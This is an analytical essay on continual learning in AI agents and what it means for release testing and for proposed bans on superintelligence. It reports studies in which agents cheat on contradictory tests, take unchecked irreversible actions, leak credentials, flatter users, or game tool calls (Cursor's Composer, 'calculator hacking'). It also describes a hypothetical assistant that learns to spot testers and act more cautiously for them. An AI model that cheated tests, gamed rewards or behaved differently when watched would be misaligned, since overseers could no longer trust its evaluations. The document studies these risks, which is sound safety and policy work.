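In a third experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests. Liang and colleagues then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with its notes. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. Some of this cheating could have looked like a gain in capability on an ordinary benchmark that counted only passed tests.

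Liang and colleagues tested mostly Anthropic's models and designed the autonomy scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the percentages do not predict how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The design still isolates the cause well, because the two conditions used the same model and task and differed only in memory.

### Safety as memory grows

Agents in real use build up thousands of records rather than a single note, and counting their mistakes over time would not show whether memory was responsible. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 1,867 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations increased for agents both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

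To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues held the test fixed and varied only the memory. They built an office assistant's memory from a stream of routine work and took a read-only snapshot every 200 interactions. They then tested the assistant with each snapshot on the same 40 messages, without saving the exchanges, so that testing didn't change the memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to the memory only if the same model replied safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

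In one example, the assistant's memory held two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering a different employee £25,000. The software had summarised these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant replied, "You will receive £20,000," a promise nobody had authorised.

For most of the eight memory designs, violations rose as the history grew. On two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and one in a university office, designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%. The rate for a short-term memory that favoured recent exchanges stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. Most of the increase remained when the team shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

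These rates are high partly because the team chose messages that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen messages produced lower rates but the same upward trend. The trend also appeared in agents that run on a user's own computer and keep notes in plain files. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes, these agents became more likely to expose passwords and other credentials.

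*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models carried out openly harmful requests, before and after they could draw on experience gathered only from benign tasks. All seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. On a test of harmful tasks in a web browser, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

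Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, the method that had improved performance on WebArena. With it, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks. When they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as with no memory, so the increase came from the content of the lessons rather than the length of the prompt. The lessons described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to stop.

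Most of the damage came early, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept falling. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks. Zhao and colleagues also cite a parallel study by Shao and colleagues, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which coined "misevolution" for harmful changes in agents that learn from their own experience. There is less research on whether repairs last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers, found little evidence about what happens when a system starts learning again after a fix.

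### Why agents can also become safer

Sun and colleagues found the opposite effect within a single session. They gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance or listing files, and then made a harmful request. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B behaved safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% after 20 tasks. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model at the start, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

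This result held across four model families and, on average, on two outside safety benchmarks. The agents also kept nearly all their skill with tools, so they had not simply stopped acting. Sun and colleagues then altered the earlier conversation to find the cause. Safety still improved when they replaced the agent's replies with short agreeable text, which suggests that the users' requests mattered most. They suspect that a run of ordinary tasks activates the cautious behaviour that models learned for working as agents, but they have not established this.

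The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the agents carried different things into the test.

| Study | What the agent had from earlier work | What the test involved | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Up to 20 tasks in the same session | Harmful requests | Better |
| Zhao and colleagues | A few lessons retrieved from past tasks | Harmful requests | Worse |
| Liang and colleagues | A note or transcript from earlier sessions | Ordinary requests with a hidden danger | Usually worse |
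| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | A growing store of past interactions | Routine office messages | Worse for most memory designs |

The form in which the model receives past experience is a better explanation for the difference than the type of request or the choice of model. In Sun's experiment, the model sees a full conversation, with each request in its original setting. In Zhao's, it sees a few general instructions for completing tasks, without the situations they came from. Liang's results mostly fit this explanation, because notes usually did more harm than transcripts. The type of request cannot explain the difference by itself, since both Sun and Zhao tested openly harmful requests. The choice of model probably can't either, since both teams used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which became safer in one study and less safe in the other.

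An agent could therefore become safer over an afternoon, as ordinary requests accumulate in its context, and less safe over several months, as general rules accumulate in its memory. None of the four teams tested both effects together, so nobody knows whether a few warm-up tasks would cancel the influence of a bad note. Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents five to ten such tasks before users interact with the agents. That seems worth trying for agents without long-term memory, but their experiments don't show that it would work for agents that have it.

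### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Two well-known failures show how user feedback can worsen a system's behaviour outside a laboratory. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Users sent it racist and abusive material, sometimes through a feature that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay soon posted offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company had run user studies and built filters before the launch, but said it had not foreseen this kind of coordinated attack. Microsoft never published a full technical account, so it is unclear how much of the offensive output Tay had learned to produce and how much it was only repeating.

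The second case was OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

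GPT-4o changed only when OpenAI released a new version, whereas Tay changed as people talked to it. OpenAI collected the ratings, trained the new version and tested it before release, much as Cursor does with its coding model. The new version did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released it.

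## What a test before release certifies

OpenAI's testers missed the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even though they tested the same version that people later used. When a system keeps learning, people use a different version from the one tested, so the test result is useful only to someone who knows how much the system could have changed since.

### Why the certificate lapses

The case against relying on a release test is short enough to set out in full:

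1. A certificate describes the state that testers examined.
2. Continual learning changes that state after release.
3. Some changes of state could take a system over the line that a ban draws.
4. Therefore, once a system has learned, its certificate alone cannot show that it is still on the permitted side.

Even if this conclusion holds, the system may learn for years and stay well within the law, but the authority couldn't know that from the original test. Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. Memory has added only modest ability in experiments so far, so a system that tested far below the line may have no realistic way of reaching it. But anyone who argues this needs an estimate of how much the system can learn, which an ordinary release test doesn't provide.

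In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article, Fazl Barez illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. It passes its test before release because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code. Over the next six months, it gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities by working with security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Other users, many with honest reasons, object to its refusals, and because the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously with them than with anyone else.

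CodeBot's growing skill at exploitation could directly change whether a ban allows it, because breaking into computer networks is one of the precursor skills in ControlAI's draft. Weaker refusals would not make CodeBot more skilled, but they would let more people use the skill it has. If CodeBot learned to recognise tests, the next test would be less reliable. Barez also points out that the training that made CodeBot refuse is stored in the same weights that the updates alter, so a model can forget its safety training just as it can forget old skills.

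Something similar has happened to a real coding model, Cursor's Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalized. This happened during ordinary use, without anyone attacking the model.

Barez writes that the evaluation of such a system "has a half-life", though the comparison slightly overstates how predictably a test result goes out of date. A radioactive element decays at a known, constant rate, so physicists can calculate how much will remain after a year. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for test results, and it is unlikely to be constant, since one badly worded note can change an agent's behaviour more than weeks of routine work.

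### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers give a system 300 tasks, chosen at random from some range, and it fails none of them, where a failure might be carrying out a harmful request. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of passing all 300 tasks would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore fail at least one task in over 95% of such tests, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

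Drug regulators rely on the same reasoning. If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls this shortcut the rule of three.

Now let the system learn. One way to measure an update is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of outputs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event:

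TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over every possible set of outputs A

If the system complies with a harmful request 2% of the time in its old state and 2.1% of the time in its new state, the distance is at least 0.1 percentage points. It could be larger, because the probability of some other event may have changed more.

Failure is one of these events. An update that moves the distribution by at most 0.1% can therefore raise the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The distances also add up, so after 50 such updates the system can be no more than 5% away from the state that passed the test. This gives

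failure rate after 50 updates ≤ 1% + (50 × 0.1%) = 6%

with the same 95% confidence as before.

The 6% is a ceiling, which the system would reach only if every update pushed it towards failure. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 50 updates take about ten days. After 990 updates, or just under seven months, the ceiling is 100% and the certificate no longer rules out any failure rate. More testing before release hardly helps, because 3,000 clean trials would cut the first term from 1% to 0.1% but still leave the ceiling at 5.1% after 50 updates. Running 300 new trials on the current system would bring the ceiling back to 1% if they were all clean.

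Statisticians who estimate a changing quantity face the same trade-off. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error into a statistical part, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a drift part, which can grow as the sample includes older data. An authority therefore can't simply pool January's trials with June's, because the older trials would enlarge the sample but could add drift error if the system has changed since January.

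The calculation depends on the 0.1%. Many researchers have assumed they know a limit on the change from one step to the next, and *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) calls this assumption unrealistic. The paper studies changes in the data a learner receives, but the difficulty is the same for a deployed system. If nobody knows a limit on the size of an update, the current failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however well the system did on the old test.

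A limit that applied to every prompt would also rule out most useful learning. When a user corrects a system about a fact, its answer to that question should change almost completely, which means a total variation distance near 100% for that prompt. Harmful changes can be just as abrupt. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's own notes raised its rate of unchecked irreversible actions by at least 65 percentage points, 650 times the change the example allows for one update. A limit on the average change over typical prompts would be easier to meet, but it would not cover unusual prompts.

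Measuring how much an update changes a system is better than assuming a limit. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method for approving updates by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Where the two agree, the new version can't be worse, so people need to judge only the cases where they differ. If the versions disagree on 0.4% of inputs, the failure rate on inputs like those tested can have risen by at most 0.4 percentage points. When disagreement is rare enough, the method allows an update to be approved without anyone judging any answers.

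This comparison would suit a service like Cursor's, which has distinct checkpoints. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers rarely match word for word even when nothing has changed. Someone would also have to repeat the comparison for every user's separate memory.

### Why a capability threshold is harder to bound

The calculation puts an upper limit on how often a system fails on a given range of tasks. But a superintelligence ban depends on what the system can do, and small changes in behaviour can add up to large changes in ability.

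*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* relates a model's accuracy on each step to the length of task it can complete. If the model gets each step right with a constant probability p and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing H steps without an error is p^H. It therefore completes tasks of H = ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Length of task completed half the time |
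|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once a system's accuracy at each step is high, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases the length of task it can complete. An update that raised accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% could stay within the 0.1% limit for each step and still double that length. The system's chance of completing a 500-step intrusion into a computer network would rise from 37% to 61%. The exact figures are only illustrative, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes.

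A failure rate is also an average, whereas a capability is closer to a maximum, the best a system could do with the right prompts, tools and extra training. Testers call the search for that maximum "elicitation". A system may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation method affected performance much more than changing the model version.

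Some systems write their own notes and skills, and a good note works much like a good prompt. Such a system could cross a legal threshold with no change to its weights, by finding a better way to use ability it already had. In that case, the testers would have underestimated its ability from the beginning.

### When a changed system is still the certified one

A system's name is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to check that the system in use is still the same product instead of doing all this measurement. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up and varied only the founder's name and university. The audit made 5,400 calls in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later, with identical prompts and the same dated model identifier.

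The overall pattern of bias had changed more than chance would easily explain. The premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and a premium for French names had disappeared, although neither change alone was conclusive under the strictest test. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it delivered the model.

In all 16 runs, with models from five companies, founders from elite universities received more money. The direction of this bias stayed the same for a year, although its size changed. A certificate might hold up in a similar way, so a finding that a system is far below superintelligence should stay accurate longer than a finding that it is just below the line.

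Continual learning makes version numbers even less helpful. Barez sees no natural boundary at which a model becomes a new version, whether after one million interactions or ten million. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning should continue after deployment, advises developers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts" and to evaluate them continually.

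Under a European Union rule of thumb, a modification that uses a third of the original training computation may create a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) doubts that computation captures the differences that matter. A twenty-word note takes almost no computation to write but can make an agent stop asking for permission.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes that a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function and requirements and continues to meet those requirements to the same degree. Ferrario's example is a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but the clinicians find that its explanations have become useless and want a full reassessment. Under Ferrario's test, the clinicians are probably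 right, unless the provider had planned for these changes and the system still performs as well as it should.

For a ban, this approach is better than counting updates. CodeBot would legally remain the same system after a million updates that taught it various companies' house styles, but not after one that taught it to break into banks. But to apply the test, the authority has to know whether the system still meets the requirements, which the lapsed certificate was supposed to establish. The authority can use a legal definition of "same system" to decide when to reassess a system, but it still needs new evidence. Current law often doesn't require reassessment. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), many changes to a model need no fresh assessment under the EU's AI Act, even though they alter how far people should rely on its outputs.

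Copies of a learning system can also diverge from each other after release. Ferrario finds that the Act has a rule for a system that changes over time, but none for deciding when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same at a given moment. After 50 updates of at most 0.1% each, two copies, A and B, could each be 5% away from the state that passed the test, in opposite directions, and so 10% away from each other. If an inspector then runs 300 trials on A without a failure, the inspector can infer that A's failure rate is below 1%, but only that B's is below 11%. The original release test gave a tighter limit for B, at 6%. A spot check of one user's copy may therefore be worse evidence about another user's copy than the original certificate was.

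### How much evaluators can anticipate

The strongest reply to the lapse argument is that a good release test already covers more than one state of the system. Evaluators fine-tune models, give them tools and try to bring out hidden abilities. If specialists with full access can't get a system near the ban's threshold, ordinary use is unlikely to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends that testers look for whatever a motivated bad actor could get out of the model through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computation, because this helps to set an upper bound on the risk.

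The reply works well when a model is far from superintelligent. If weeks of expert training leave a small model very bad at planning, a few saved notes will not make it superintelligent. When the model is closer to the threshold, it is hard to know when the testers have done enough. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" to how much elicitation to attempt. A deployed system may also learn from millions of people for years, and learn about tools that did not exist when specialists tested it. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that current practice has much the same aim as their own proposal, but object that it ignores specific information about how people will use the system.

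Elicitation is less useful for judging propensity. In the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) mentions that someone turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into a "base" model, one without the later training that shapes its behaviour, just by training it on a small collection of web text. If so little training can undo a model's good behaviour, the worst case is bad for almost any model, and an authority would learn little from it about how a year of ordinary use is likely to change a model's behaviour.

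In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to directly forecast how a model will behave in ordinary use. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the team applies the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

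The forecasts were good, though uneven. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The models also seldom recognised the simulation as a test. A detector classified nearly all the traditional evaluations as tests but flagged simulated conversations about as often as real ones.

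For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better on average than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

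Other gaps are harder to close. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may not reflect what people will ask of a more capable model, or of one with new tools. Failure rates can also change after release. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods.

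The simulation's most important omission for a ban is learning. The model writes one reply, and the next conversation begins with the model unchanged. The method forecasts how a fixed model will treat real users, which is valuable, but not how learning from those users will change it. It also counts misbehaviour and does not test the limits of what the model can do.

### Testing a system while it learns

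Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting a system learn under observation before release. Evaluators would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. They would write some of the inputs, including attacks. Simulated users would supply others and react to the system's answers, and in some runs the system would choose its own next task. After each round, the system would learn as it would in public use.

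The evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals, test the system's capabilities and propensities, and then let it continue. Without the pause, the tests would become part of the system's experience, and Chan warns that a model tested repeatedly while it learns might adapt to them. For CodeBot, the evaluators might simulate six months of work with security researchers, impatient developers and a few criminals, and test it after every simulated week. They could then track how its abilities and refusals changed over time, and compare the effects of different kinds of users.

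No authority could repeat such tests on every instance after release. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually even on one changing model, and imagines a world in which half of all adults have an assistant that learns about their lives. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predictive monitors, which would use an instance's current state and likely next inputs to forecast its later behaviour, such as whether a certain capability will pass a threshold. Developers would train the monitors on the sandbox records, each of which contains a state, the interactions that followed and the measured result. A monitor would also have to estimate its own uncertainty and raise an alarm when an instance became hard to predict.

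In 2025, Eric Bigelow and colleagues set a small precedent by building a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. Nobody appears to have built a monitor that can forecast how behaviour will shift over months of learning in memory or weights.

### Why a clean sandbox cannot settle the matter

A monitor can work only if similar instances with similar experiences turn out similarly. Many physical systems don't meet this condition. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially, which is why meteorologists can't forecast the weather months ahead even though they understand the physics well.

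If the difference between two instances doubled every ten sessions, a difference of one part in a million would grow to full size after about 200 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by only about 100 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this kind of sensitivity is plausible in all three forms of continual learning, but they have not shown that it occurs in a deployed system. A firm limit on each update would contain the divergence, because two instances can't drift further apart than their updates allow. Without such a limit, the monitor could be accurate in the sandbox and wrong within weeks of release.

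The second obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. For example, an agent might usually settle into asking before it acts. Its notes record that asking went well, so it keeps asking. But one unusual week might leave it with notes about acting alone, which would lead it to act alone more often and write more notes of the same kind. If every sandbox run began in the cautious basin and stayed there, the evaluators would never discover the other one. Users could make the problem worse by rewarding whichever habit the agent had already formed.

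Evaluators need very little evidence to prove that either problem exists. Two nearly identical runs that diverge rapidly are enough to demonstrate sensitivity, and one run that settles somewhere new is enough to show that there is another attractor. To prove that neither problem exists, evaluators would have to know something about every state the system could reach, including those that never occurred in the sandbox. Every sandbox run could end well even if a rare series of inputs could still send the system somewhere dangerous.

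By the rule of three, if 300 simulated deployments all stay below the ban's threshold, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar deployments would cross it. In a service with 100 million separately learning instances, 1% is a million, and the ban is meant to prevent even one from crossing. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the simulation, but attackers would look for inputs that the evaluators missed.

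More runs would lower the percentage but never bring it to zero, so a guarantee would have to come from the system's design. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers look for contractive update rules, which bring different states closer together as the system learns and so make its long-term behaviour easier to predict. They leave open whether a general-purpose system can avoid both obstacles, because nobody has yet run the experiments needed to find out.

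## Whether a ban covers a system that could learn to become superintelligent

A system that keeps learning can pass its release test and gain the forbidden ability months later. Whether releasing it would break a ban depends on what the drafters mean by superintelligence. They might mean only a system that already has that ability, or also one that could acquire it.

### What "can" means in the definitions

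The Future of Life Institute's context paragraph for the Statement describes AI that "can" outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. On the normal reading of "can", the Statement is about present ability. Someone who says she can speak Portuguese normally means that she already speaks it. A gifted linguist who has never studied Portuguese can speak it only in the looser sense that she could learn it by next summer.

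The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Its definition of AI explicitly includes systems that learn from experience, but a system counts as superintelligent only once its performance reaches that level.

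Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, instead describes a superintelligence that would still have much to learn when it is deployed. In a November 2025 interview, he agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was proposing "a mind which can learn to do every single job", and that this was superintelligence. He argued that people have overrated the idea of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything, a standard that even humans don't meet because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know very much yet. It would go off to be a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

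On the day of its release, this learner would be worse at medicine than an ordinary doctor and worse at law than an ordinary lawyer. A prosecutor who relied on the normal meaning of "can" would have no case, although Sutskever would already call the system superintelligent. The learner might beat every human at learning, which is itself a cognitive task, but one task is not "essentially all" of them. The system might meet the same definition if testers let it practise first. They could reasonably give it a month at each job, since human experts have had years of practice before any such comparison.

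Two American bills come closer to covering what a system could become. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put before the U.S. Congress in September 2025 has nearly the same wording. Lawyers could argue about both "easily" and "modified". Modification usually means that somebody changes a system on purpose, which doesn't happen when a system improves by working in a hospital. In the Sanders–Casar definition, the phrase "can easily be modified" applies only to the half that compares a system with human performance. The other half, on disempowering humanity, covers systems that "have sufficient capabilities" and doesn't mention modification.

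| Definition | What makes a system superintelligent | Whether potential counts |
|---|---|---|
| The Statement's context paragraph | It outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not on the normal reading |
| MIRI's treaty draft | It could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Not in the definition, though a separate clause restricts progress towards it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | It matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | For human performance only, if modification would be easy |
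| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | It has every characteristic on a list | Yes, if modification would be easy |
| Sutskever | It can learn to do every job | Yes |

Developers would need to know before release whether the ban covers a system that could learn to become superintelligent. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violations of the Sanders–Casar bill could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison.

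### Three possible rules

A drafter could settle the question with one of three rules. Let C(z) be the capability of a system in state z, on whatever scale the ban uses, and let L be the legal limit. A real ban might need several scales, such as one for hacking and one for manipulation, but a single scale is enough to compare the rules.

Under a present-capability rule, a system is unlawful if C(z) > L now.

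Under a reach rule, a system is unlawful if its reachable capability R(z) is above L. Reachable capability is the highest capability a system could attain by learning from a stated range of inputs within a stated time and amount of computation:

R(z) = max C(z′), taken over every state z′ that the update rule could produce from z within those limits

Under a probability rule, a system is unlawful if its chance of crossing L in ordinary use during a stated period is greater than a value q that legislators choose.

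A system that breaks the present-capability rule also breaks the reach rule, because its present state counts as reachable, but the reverse is not always true. If only a determined expert could teach a system to become superintelligent, the system would break the reach rule but probably not the probability rule.

The present-capability rule is the easiest to apply. Evaluators already run the necessary tests, although they would have to repeat them as the system learned.

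To apply the reach rule, an authority would need specialists who try to teach the system past the ban's threshold, as well as examiners to test it. If the specialists succeeded within the permitted inputs, time and computation, they would have proved that the system's reach was too high. If they failed, better teachers might still succeed, so an upper limit would have to come from the system's design. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a 2026 forum post, treats whether updates are bounded as a substantial factor in how worrying these systems would be. It also raises the question of whether a bounded system could do all the learning that a job requires. If it couldn't, developers would be under commercial pressure to remove the bounds.

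The probability rule corresponds to a question that Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to answer, which is how likely a system is to develop undesirable behaviour or abilities over typical sequences of inputs. For a superintelligence ban, the acceptable probability would be extremely low. If legislators accepted a 1% chance that even one of a million independent instances would cross the ban's threshold, each instance could have at most about a one in 100 million chance of crossing it. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million simulated deployments without a crossing to show this. Forecasts of the risk are also too low when the tests omit a rare, high-risk kind of task that later turns up in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reproduces this problem in its experiments.

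### A learner that starts below the line

Suppose a ban sets the legal limit at 100 points on a capability scale. A frozen model scores 90 at release. A system that keeps learning scores only 60 at release but gains a point a week from its work, so it reaches the limit after 40 weeks. Under the present-capability rule, both systems are lawful at release, and the frozen one looks more dangerous.

Under a reach rule with a one-year limit, the learner is unlawful from the start, because it could reach 112 within the year. With a 26-week limit, it is lawful at first, because it could reach only 86. It becomes unlawful just after week 14, when it scores 74 and could reach 100 within the next 26 weeks. The authority then has about 26 weeks to act before the crossing. The time limit is in effect a warning period, so legislators could base it on how long inspectors would need to confirm a finding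 and stop the system.

Real learning would be less steady than this. If a system improved faster as it learned, the authority would have less warning, unless its estimate of the system's reach had included the acceleration.

Judging a system only by its present capabilities also makes it unclear who broke the law. The product was lawful when the developer released it, and it became superintelligent nine months later while doing a customer's work. Sanders and Casar would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence. A court would have to decide whether the customer had developed superintelligence by giving the system that work.

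### One learner in a laboratory and another at a help desk

Suppose a chemistry laboratory and a furniture shop each use a copy of the same learner, and both copies start with identical weights and empty memories. The laboratory uses its copy to plan experiments, and the shop uses its copy on the help desk. After a year, the laboratory's copy may know a great deal about research, and the shop's copy may know a great deal about customer problems such as missing screws.

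If the reach rule counts any input the system could receive, the two copies have the same legal status on release day, because the shop's copy would learn chemistry just as quickly if somebody sent it chemistry material. If the rule counts only the inputs each customer is allowed to supply, the laboratory's copy may be unlawful while the shop's is lawful. The authority would then be licensing particular uses of a model, and would have to check that the shop kept to its permitted inputs and that nobody copied the laboratory's memory into the shop's system.

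The probability rule also separates the two copies, because their ordinary use differs so much. But the low estimate for the shop could be wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn about cross-domain transfer, in which improving one capability also improves another that seems unrelated. For example, they cite a finding that adding computer code to a model's pre-training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. A system might therefore learn more from help-desk work than its operator intended.

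### Many instances that merge what they learned

Patel described a case in which copies of one model each learn a job somewhere in the economy, and their learning is then combined into a single model that can do every job. He argued that this model would be functionally superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever expected strong pressure to deploy such learners widely unless regulation prevented it.

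Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each spend a week learning a different job. No copy comes close to outperforming humans at essentially all tasks, so under a present-capability rule every copy is lawful until they merge. The combined system then has 1,000 weeks of experience, or about 19 years, but a reach rule that counted calendar time for each copy would count only one week. The time limit would have to cover the total experience of all the copies that can share what they learn, and the law would have to treat those copies as one system.

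Agents that keep notes in files can merge what they have learned by doing little more than copying the notes, although the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested often failed to reuse what they had learned. Merging learning stored in the weights is technically harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, explains that shared weights let a system reuse what it has learned, but one lesson may interfere with another. Separate modules keep the lessons apart, but they need more storage, and the system must choose the right module for each task.

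### A system that crosses the line and then forgets

A learning system could also exceed the limit and later fall back below it. It might rise above 100 in week 30, move to different work, and forget enough to fall to 90 by week 35. Quarterly tests in weeks 26 and 39 would miss this, although the system would have been unlawful for about five weeks under the present-capability rule.

Researchers measure forgetting against a system's earlier peak, as *Physical AI* notes, so testers who missed the peak wouldn't know how much the system had lost. Some forgetting is temporary. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identified a "stability gap", in which a network's performance on old tasks drops when it starts learning a new one and then recovers. A test during the drop could place a system below the ban's threshold shortly before it recovered. The paper recommends testing after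 every training step where possible, especially in safety-critical uses, though this takes much more computing time.

Under the reach rule, the system would probably still be unlawful in week 35, because it could relearn what it had known, and anyone with a snapshot from week 32 could restore that state. This seems right, since the forgotten ability is still easy to recover. The system might also have used its ability while it had it, for instance to write instructions that a weaker system could follow later. The probability rule therefore needs the words "at any time". If it covered only a system's capability at the end of the year, this one would count as safe.

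### Why reach must have limits

If a ban covered any system that could learn to become superintelligent, with no limit on the amount of further training considered, it would ban almost every large model. With unlimited training, almost any of them could reach almost any capability, because enough updates could replace every weight it started with. The authority would then be measuring what training can achieve in general, and would learn very little about the particular system.

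The limit on the range of inputs matters because an input can contain ready-made ability. A mediocre agent might improve at once if someone gave it a library of skills from a much stronger system. The time limit sets the warning period. The limit on computation, which drafters could express in FLOP, keeps a complete retraining from counting as something the product could learn in use.

The word "easily" in the two American bills partly limits what the ban covers, because it excludes changes that take great effort. But the word is too vague for developers to plan around. A clearer rule might forbid any system that could become superintelligent within a year, through its own update rule, on inputs that its licence permits, using no more than 1% of its original training computation. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody yet has the evidence to choose them well.

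Companies may design around precise limits. If the ban covered any system that could become superintelligent within a year, a company might build one that would take thirteen months, so that it was legal on release day. This would work only if the authority assessed the system once. If the authority repeated the assessment from the system's current state, the system would become illegal after about a month.

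### Useful systems that never approach the line

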